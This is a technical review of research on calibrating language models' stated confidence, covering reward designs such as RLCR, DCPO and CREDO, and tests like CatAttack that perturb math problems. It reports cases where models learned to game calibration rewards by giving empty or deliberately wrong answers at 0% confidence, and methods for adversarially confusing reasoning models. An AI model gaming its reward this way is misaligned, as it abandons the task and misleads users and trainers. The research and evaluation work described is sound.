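Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group of three rollouts predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The table shows each prediction's advantage if the event happens, its advantage if it doesn't, and its average advantage over many trials.

| Prediction | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average, with division | Average, without division |
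|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.25 | +1.15 | −0.53 | −0.005 |
| 70% | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.017 |
| 80% | +1.19 | −1.29 | +0.45 | −0.012 |

If GRPO didn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, predicting 70% for an event that happens 70% of the time would earn the highest average reward. Predicting 80% instead would gain 0.13 when the event happens and lose 0.41 when it doesn't, which lowers the average. But the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so GRPO divides them by a larger standard deviation (0.28 instead of 0.12). This makes the gain and the loss about the same size, and since the event happens 70% of the time, predicting 80% now raises the average reward. As the predictions rise, the two standard deviations move further apart, which pushes the predictions higher still.

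Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and with PPO and RLOO, which don't either. PPO subtracts a reward predicted by a second network, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts. The first test used synthetic data with known probabilities and a tiny model that picks a number from 1% to 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. AUROC here measures how well the predicted probabilities separate events that happened from events that didn't.

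| Algorithm | ECE, made-up data | AUROC, made-up data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the made-up data, GRPO pushed its prediction to 99% for every event with a true probability above one half and to 1% for all others. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four algorithms, since it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. Changing how tightly the clip limited each update made no difference, which leaves the division as the cause. The gene result may overstate the harm in practice. GRPO's validation score began to drop early, and a developer would probably stop training sooner than the researchers, who continued in order to see where its predictions would end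 up.

Ma and colleagues cite this work as evidence that RLVR harms calibration, but it doesn't explain their results. In ordinary training on mathematics, where the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, the division scales all the advantages for a question by the same factor, without changing which responses training favours. The flaw matters when developers reward a model for its stated probabilities. The other three algorithms also show that reinforcement learning can produce well-calibrated predictions when the reward scores them.

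### Reasoning models that express confidence better

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model reasoned about the question, assessed its answer and then chose one of ten labelled confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance (0.0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The table shows results on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions.

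| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 51.7% → 53.5% | 0.297 → 0.226 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1-32B | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

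Higher accuracy can't explain these improvements, because three of the four reasoning models were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts. The non-reasoning models were heavily overconfident. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct stated a confidence in one of the top two ranges for more than 80% of its answers.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full results show a fourth exception, in which R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a slightly higher ECE on one set of mathematics questions. The main tables give identical figures for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B on all six sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. Thinking still improved calibration in a separate test that used only verbal labels, where Qwen3-32B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.169 to 0.079 with thinking mode on.

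The improvement seems to come from what the model writes while it thinks. When Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning short at different points, the reasoning models' confidence was generally more accurate the later the cut, while ordinary models showed no steady improvement. They also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again. Removing the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing its explicit assessment of its confidence raised ECE only to 0.063.

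Ordinary models can gain the same benefit without further training. GLM-4-32B's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126 when the prompt included three examples of this slower style of thinking. But making a model think longer by adding "Wait" to the end of its reasoning did not reliably help.

How the prompt asks for confidence also affects the result. When it asked for a plain probability instead of one of ten ranges, ECE on NonambigQA averaged 0.35 for the reasoning models and 0.33 for the ordinary ones. The reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, which means their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. They did this in every format, but were better calibrated than the ordinary models only in some.

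### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ in what they compare and how they read confidence.

| Study | Comparison | Confidence reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Same model before and after GRPO, thinking off | Token probabilities and a stated number | Mixed calibration errors; lower AUROC on mathematics |
| CARE-RFT | Small base models before and after reinforcement learning | Agreement among ten samples | Higher ECE, mainly without a KL penalty |
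| Bereket and Leskovec | Four training algorithms | A stated probability that earns the reward | Only standard GRPO overconfident |
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning models and ordinary counterparts | One of ten labelled ranges | Lower ECE and higher AUROC in most cases |

Most of these results can be true together. Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers, which raises token probabilities and agreement, while long reasoning gives the model more evidence to use when it states its confidence. Yoon and colleagues measured the benefit of that reasoning but not the effect of reinforcement learning, because none of their comparisons tests the same model before and after that training. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned to reason by imitation, and the Qwen3-32B comparison uses one model in two modes.

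These studies come closest to contradicting each other on stated confidence. Its AUROC fell after GRPO in Qwen3-8B but was nearly always higher in the reasoning models. Thinking is the most likely explanation, since Qwen3-8B wrote short solutions with few chances to consider an alternative. *Thinking Out Loud* found lower calibration error after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone, which also suggests that the training does not generally harm stated confidence. A firmer answer would require comparing the same long-reasoning model before and after training with an ordinary outcome reward, which none of these four studies did.

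### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

For current models, the most widely reported figures come from a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Models state their confidence from 0% to 100%, and the score is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

RMS error = √(Σ (n_b/N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)²)

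For the ten answers above, it is 0.164, or 16.4%.

The reported calibration error has fallen a long way since early 2025. The last column of the table shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always gave 95% as its confidence. The 2025 results come from Phan and colleagues, the February 2026 results from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the latest results from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

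| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always said 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, early 2025 | 8.0% | 83% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1, early 2025 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-5 Pro, February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 34.4% | 46% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 45.9% | 50% | 49% |
| Highest accuracy on the latest leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 40% |
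| Second-highest accuracy on the latest leaderboard | 46.5% | 20% | 49% |

The most accurate model's calibration error is less than half of o1's, but it is almost exactly what the model would get by stating 95% confidence on every question. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain the improvement. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had somewhat lower errors than constant confidence would give them, which means they lowered their confidence on at least some of these questions.

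The exam makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues accepted most questions only if several leading models of the time had answered them wrongly. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and on an exam built only from the questions it missed, it would show 90% confidence and get nothing right. This affects newer models less because the selection didn't use their mistakes. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some confident right answers are marked wrong. A 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the organizers have since released a corrected version of the exam.

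Neither problem explains the differences between models on the same exam. The second- and third-place models on Scale Labs' leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their RMS calibration errors are 20% and 51%. The second-place model's average stated confidence can't be higher than about 67%, because the RMS error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The third-place model's average must be much higher, or its confidence must be far too high on some questions and far too low on others.

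## Training models to report calibrated confidence

An ordinary outcome reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so nothing in training stops the model from saying 95% every time. Developers can make the stated confidence part of the reward, but some plausible formulas reward exaggerated confidence, and others reward deliberately wrong answers.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a penalty S(q, c) to a stated confidence q, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule is proper if a model with a probability p of being right gets its lowest average penalty by stating q = p.

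The absolute error, |q − c|, isn't a proper scoring rule. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it reports 100%, its average penalty is 0.40.

Squaring the error solves this problem. The average penalty, which is what the Brier score measures, becomes

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. The penalty is now 0.24 for saying 60% and still 0.40 for saying 100%.

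The squared-error penalty on stated confidence can't be the whole reward, because a model can avoid it completely by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on this penalty alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### RLCR's reward

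Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error from the usual reward for a right answer:

R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. The average reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Stating q = p is still best, and it gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.20. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing.

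Under RLCR, the reward for improving accuracy varies between questions. Raising a calibrated model's chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the ordinary expected reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's. At any stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so a model that states 10% confidence on a hard problem gains only 0.2 by solving it. This could slow learning on hard problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would partly offset the effect, but Damani and colleagues leave it out. Bereket and Leskovec's experiments suggest that leaving it out is safer, because the division pushed stated probabilities to extremes.

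### Why log loss can reward wrong answers

Log loss is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If it replaces the squared error in RLCR, an honest model's average reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 this is −0.07, which is worse than the 0 a model gets for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

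Damani and colleagues work out which scoring rules avoid this. If a right answer earns a bonus of λ, the reward always favours accuracy only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

The left side is the calibration penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, when the model states confidence p. For the squared error it is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds RLCR's bonus of 1. No smaller bonus would be enough. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, a deliberately wrong answer would earn more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever p was below 50%. For log loss the left side is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

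They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with squared error, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and was well calibrated. When trained with log loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration score was perfect. However, a model trained with log loss on ordinary factual questions didn't collapse into invalid answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error. The risk of collapse therefore depends on the task, and probably on how often the model is unsure.

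### RLCR inside and outside its training domain

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty. They trained one model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and another on mathematics problems. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score.

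| Training set and method | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward plus a confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
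| Mathematics, ordinary reward plus a confidence classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether each answer is right. It does about as well as RLCR on familiar mathematics but worse on new subjects, and it requires running two models.

Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still reached an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

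The averages for other domains hide large errors in both directions. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA got 91.3% of a set of common-sense questions right but had an ECE of 0.30, so it was probably very underconfident. On SimpleQA it got 12.1% right and had an ECE of 0.34 because it was overconfident. The ordinary model appeared very well calibrated on the common-sense questions, with an ECE of 0.09, only because it always stated 85% to 100% confidence and happened to be right about 91% of the time.

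Better calibration also doesn't make the answers true. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the ordinary model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence. RLCR models' confidences can also be inconsistent with each other. On unfamiliar questions, the confidences they gave to competing answers in different runs often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than the ordinary model's.

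### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like RLCR's necessarily reduces accuracy, because the update that raises accuracy and the update that reduces overconfidence point in opposing directions.

Their proof is for a single question. Let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to the response. The accuracy t is the average of R over many responses, and the overall confidence C is the average of φ. The proof assumes that the model is overconfident (C > t) and that correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so the covariance Cov(R, φ) is positive.

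Raising accuracy means making right responses more probable. Since these carry more confidence, C rises as well. The proof measures how well two updates agree by their effect on the model's output probabilities, and finds that the update for accuracy and an update that raises C have an agreement of Cov(R, φ). Reducing overconfidence means lowering C, so the agreement between the accuracy and calibration updates is

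−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a gap between C and t. Both factors are positive for an overconfident model, so the agreement is negative.

The mistake is in the last step. The penalty depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and an update that raises accuracy narrows the gap from below. The appendix defines the penalty with accuracy inside it but then differentiates only with respect to C, as if accuracy were fixed. With a squared penalty, (C − t)², and the missing term restored, the agreement is

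2(C − t) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

This is positive for any overconfident model that gets the question right only some of the time. The covariance could equal the variance only if every right response had 100% confidence and every wrong one 0%, and such a model wouldn't be overconfident.

Improving a model's accuracy can also improve its calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. Its average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points too high. If its accuracy rises to 70%, its average confidence rises only to 92%, so the gap shrinks to 22 points.

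RLCR scores each response against its own result instead of comparing averages, which creates a milder conflict. When the stated confidence q is below 50%, the squared error alone is lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. The reward for correctness always offsets this, so the advantage of a right answer shrinks to 2q but never becomes negative. The conflict therefore affects models that honestly report low confidence, whereas the proof is about overconfident models.

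The paper's appendix also weakens its proof that training must end with all probability on one response, by showing that any mixture of correct responses scores equally well.

Experiments are a better guide to what RLCR costs. The table compares ordinary training with RLCR on mathematics.

| Study | Model | Accuracy, ordinary → RLCR | ECE, ordinary → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
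| *RL-ARC* | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| *RL-ARC* | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| *RL-ARC* | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 64.3% → 59.8% | 0.22 → 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 7B | 78.9% → 78.6% | 0.21 → 0.09 |
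| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 30B | 83.3% → 82.6% | 0.16 → 0.03 |

RLCR usually lowers accuracy, by between 0.2 and 7.4 points. But Fan and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 3.4 points in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The effect seems to depend on the model and the training set-up, which is evidence against a fundamental conflict between accuracy and calibration.

RLCR's weaker reward for solving hard problems may explain part of its loss of accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, RLCR beat ordinary GRPO by 2 to 3 points on three easier problem sets but lost by 7 points on AIME 2024 and 4 points on AIME 2025. Each AIME has only 30 problems, though, and their Qwen3-14B model lost accuracy on all five sets, including the easier ones.

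### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Even if the two goals don't conflict, a single reward for the whole response gives imprecise feedback. A model that reasons well and then states a poor confidence gets a lower reward for its reasoning too. Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the method that Ma and colleagues propose, avoids this by training the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get the ordinary GRPO advantage for correctness. The confidence tokens get an advantage based on

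−|q − target|, where target = ½ × (this response's correctness) + ½ × (the group's accuracy)

In the Apollo group, where three of eight responses were right, the target is 69% for a right response and 19% for a wrong one. Using the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy.

The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, are as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
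|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

GRPO reached 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence, so DCPO lost no accuracy. DCPO's calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's. On three sets of programming problems, DCPO again matched GRPO's accuracy and cut the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

The separation itself seems to matter, since without it accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. More precise feedback could explain the improvement from separation even if the goals do not conflict.

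In theory, DCPO's formula can reward overconfidence because it uses the absolute error. Suppose a model solves a question 60% of the time and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. The confidence target is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones, so the model gets its lowest average penalty by always stating 80%. The paper's theorem about DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover this reward. The measured overconfidence was no worse than RLCR's, perhaps because a model that has finished its reasoning can often tell whether its response is right.

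Fan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with DCPO and with RLCR, and also found DCPO more accurate on mathematics (72.2% against 68.2%). But DCPO's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.217, worse than RLCR's 0.159 and about the same as ordinary GRPO's. DCPO's gain in accuracy therefore has better support than its gain in calibration.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

DCPO's mixed target uses one number to represent both how often the model solves a problem and whether a particular answer is right. CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, has the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. It scores the first against the group's accuracy and the second against whether that response is correct. In the Apollo group, the target before reasoning is 37.5% for all eight responses, and the target after answering is 100% for the three correct responses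 and 0% for the other five.

Training both from the start didn't work. The first confidence varied little within a group, so it barely affected the advantages, and it settled on a few values. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in their 7B model and the first 100 in their 30B model.

On familiar mathematics, CALIBER lowered the 7B model's ECE to 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with ordinary training. In the 30B model the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.029. To test whether the choice of targets mattered, the researchers swapped them. The 7B model trained with swapped targets was just as well calibrated on familiar mathematics, but on all three tests from other subjects, both models had a higher ECE with swapped targets.

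The reasoning changed the model's confidence only a little. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Reading confidence from output probabilities

All of these methods have the model write its confidence as a number, which it samples like any other text. If it writes 50% in half its runs and 70% in the other half when the true probability is 60%, the average is correct, but the sampling adds 0.01 to the squared error.

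CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, skips the number. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, H for high and L for low, and compare the probabilities the model gives them after its answer:

confidence = π(H) / (π(H) + π(L))

If H has a probability of 30% and L has 10%, the confidence is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. This value is computed from the output probabilities, so it changes smoothly with the model's weights. Training can therefore reduce its squared error directly instead of sampling numbers and rewarding the better ones. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose results differ most from the model's confidence, such as those that succeed despite low confidence.

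In one set of runs with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, ahead of GRPO (71.7% and 0.174), RLCR and DCPO. It also led at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The result depends on training its two tokens directly. When the researchers trained them only through the reward, ECE rose to 0.262.

Finer-grained confidence values help anyone who wants to accept only answers above some confidence threshold. On the mathematics tests, RLCR's stated confidence gave about 15 possible thresholds, and CREDO gave 372. In the most confident half of each method's answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's.

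Ordinary models already contain some of this information. For a model trained with plain GRPO, Fan and colleagues averaged all the confidence digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it sampled. This raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training but hardly changed ECE.

CREDO keeps DCPO's mixed target, and the paper proves that this biases the reported confidence. With groups of eight, if a model solves a question 60% of the time but is certain that its current answer is wrong, it scores best by reporting 26% confidence instead of 0%. CREDO also needs access to the model's output probabilities.

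### Confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* asks the model for two numbers as well, its confidence in the answer (q) and its confidence that the reasoning is sound (r). It starts from RLCR's reward and subtracts a further penalty:

- a × (q − r)² if the answer is right
- b × r² if the answer is wrong

The first term discourages a model from reporting high confidence in an answer but low confidence in the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, though no one checks whether the reasoning is sound.

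RL-ARC recovered part of the accuracy that RLCR lost. For the distilled Llama model, accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% with ordinary training, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. On other subjects, expected calibration error fell from 0.28 with RLCR to 0.19 with RL-ARC.

Some of that improvement may come from lower confidence overall, because the extra penalty makes the reward no longer proper. With a and b both at 0.5, a model that is right 60% of the time gets the highest expected reward by stating about 54% confidence. Understating confidence improves calibration on unfamiliar subjects, where these models are usually overconfident, but it doesn't help a user pick out the wrong answers. Consistent with this, AUROC on other subjects was the same as RLCR's for two of the three models and only slightly higher for the third (0.69 against 0.66).

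### New subjects and larger models

Finlay and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, because they applied several methods to the same starting model with the same data. Their version of DCPO keeps the mixed target but uses the squared error and a single reward for the whole response. The table shows ECE for the 30B model, which they trained only on mathematics. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

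| Method | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| Simplified DCPO | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The three calibration methods improve on ordinary training in every new subject, by much more than they differ from one another. The improvement also appears when the training subject changes. Fan and colleagues trained models on programming and tested them on mathematics, where ECE was 0.335 for GRPO, 0.170 for RLCR and 0.117 for CREDO.

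Accuracy on new subjects is less predictable. The 30B model answered 59.9% of GPQA questions correctly after ordinary training, 58.0% after CALIBER and only 42.8% after RLCR. In the tests for *RL-ARC*, by contrast, Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2% on other subjects after ordinary training and 51.0% after RLCR.

None of these experiments used a model larger than 30 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much today's strongest models would benefit. The remaining calibration error is also largest on questions the model usually gets wrong, where users most need a warning. After CALIBER training, the 30B model answered only about 5% of SimpleQA correctly, and its confidence in its answers was still far too high, with an ECE of 0.399.

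## Whether irrelevant or altered text changes the answer

A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone adds a misleading sentence. To test for this, researchers change questions in ways they expect to cause mistakes, while keeping the right answer the same or altering it in a known way. The table shows four kinds of change to a question asking how many days after lift-off Apollo 11 splashed down.

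| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence | "Cats sleep for most of their lives." | Still 8 |
| Change a number or symbol | Ask about Apollo 12 | 10, by the same method |
| Remove information | Don't say which mission | Ask which one |
| Alter one condition | Ask when the lunar module splashed down | It never did |

Studies commonly report the effect on accuracy in three ways. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the changed ones, in percentage points. The relative error increase is the error rate after the change divided by the error rate before it. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the change.

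The relative increase in a model's error rate and the share of its correct answers that become wrong can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose irrelevant or altered text raises a strong model's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5% and a weak model's from 40% to 60%, and neither model corrects any of its earlier mistakes. The strong model's error rate triples while the weak model's rises by half, but the strong model gets only about 3% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with a third for the weak model.

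| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 3 points | 20 points |
| Relative error increase | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Attack success rate | 3% | 33% |

The strong model's errors triple, but it still answers more than 95% of the questions correctly. Relative increases look large for strong models because they start with few errors.

Any of these measures should also be compared with how often the answer changes by chance when the prompt stays the same. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get it wrong on about 10% of repeat attempts with identical wording.

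### Cats, savings and the number 175

The figures above for the strong model are DeepSeek-R1's results on CatAttack, an early and widely known test. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would cause mistakes when added to any mathematics problem. Searching on R1 would have been slow and expensive, so they searched on DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o added text before or after a problem, a judge model checked whether V3's answer was now wrong, and GPT-4o had up to 20 tries.

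The altered text led V3 to a wrong answer on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally answered correctly (35%), and R1 also appeared to get 114 of those altered problems wrong. Human reviewers found that only 60% of the 114 still meant the same as the original, and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those. About 55 attacks therefore carried over from V3, the weaker model, to R1.

Rajeev and colleagues then took three sentences that didn't depend on the problem and added them to 225 new problems. The table shows the error rate with these sentences as a multiple of the rate without them.

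| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Could the answer possibly be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper's headline result, a threefold increase, comes from the last row, which counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences produced a wrong answer. If R1's error rate on a single try is 1.5%, three tries with no added text could produce at least one error on up to 4.5% of problems, the same as the reported figure. Chance alone would probably give less than that, because errors tend to fall on the same problems. The rows for single sentences are the fairer test, and they show error rates ranging from unchanged to doubled.

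The abstract says the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, which doesn't match the table. One of the paper's illustrations also swaps the answers to a problem about two people's weights. It lists 171.43 as the original answer and 160 as the answer after the misleading question, but 160 is correct.

The other two sentences are not entirely irrelevant. In one problem, a shop owner has monthly expenses of $1,500 and earns back $25,000 in ten months, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. With the advice about saving added, the answer became $4,625, the result of assuming that she puts aside 20% of her profit. This misreading is understandable because the advice comes at the end of a problem about money.

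The added text also made responses longer. Length more than doubled for 16.2% of R1's responses, 32.5% of the distilled model's, 9.9% of o1's and 6.0% of o3-mini's. Some of these increases would occur without the added text, because length varies between runs. In one example, R1 used 2,346 tokens to reach the correct answer to a triangle problem, 61. Asked whether the answer might be around 175, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because of that suggestion.

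### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Changing what a problem asks lowers accuracy far more than adding an irrelevant sentence. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and had mathematically trained PhD students write two variants of each. The simple variant usually changes the numbers, and the original method still works. The hard variant looks almost the same as the original problem but needs a different, harder method.

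| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Changing the numbers hardly affected the three reasoning models. On the hard variants, o1-mini looks more robust than GPT-4o in points lost (16 versus 28) but less robust in the relative increase in errors, since its errors nearly quadrupled while GPT-4o's didn't quite double.

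Part of the drop reflects harder mathematics. To estimate how much came from memorization, meaning that the model applied a method it had learned for the original problem, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to it. One original problem asks for the probability that three people picked at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people present in a set order, and consecutive presenters must have been sitting next to each other. The second presenter then has to be the middle person, so the answer is 1/36. Claude sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

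Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found much larger drops on much easier problems. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly brain-teasers and school puzzles. In one pair, the original problem is to find when two cars 300 km apart will meet if they drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h (after about 2.3 hours). In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

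A model might reasonably treat such a change as a typo and answer the question the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, telling the model that the problem was correct and should be taken literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
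| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

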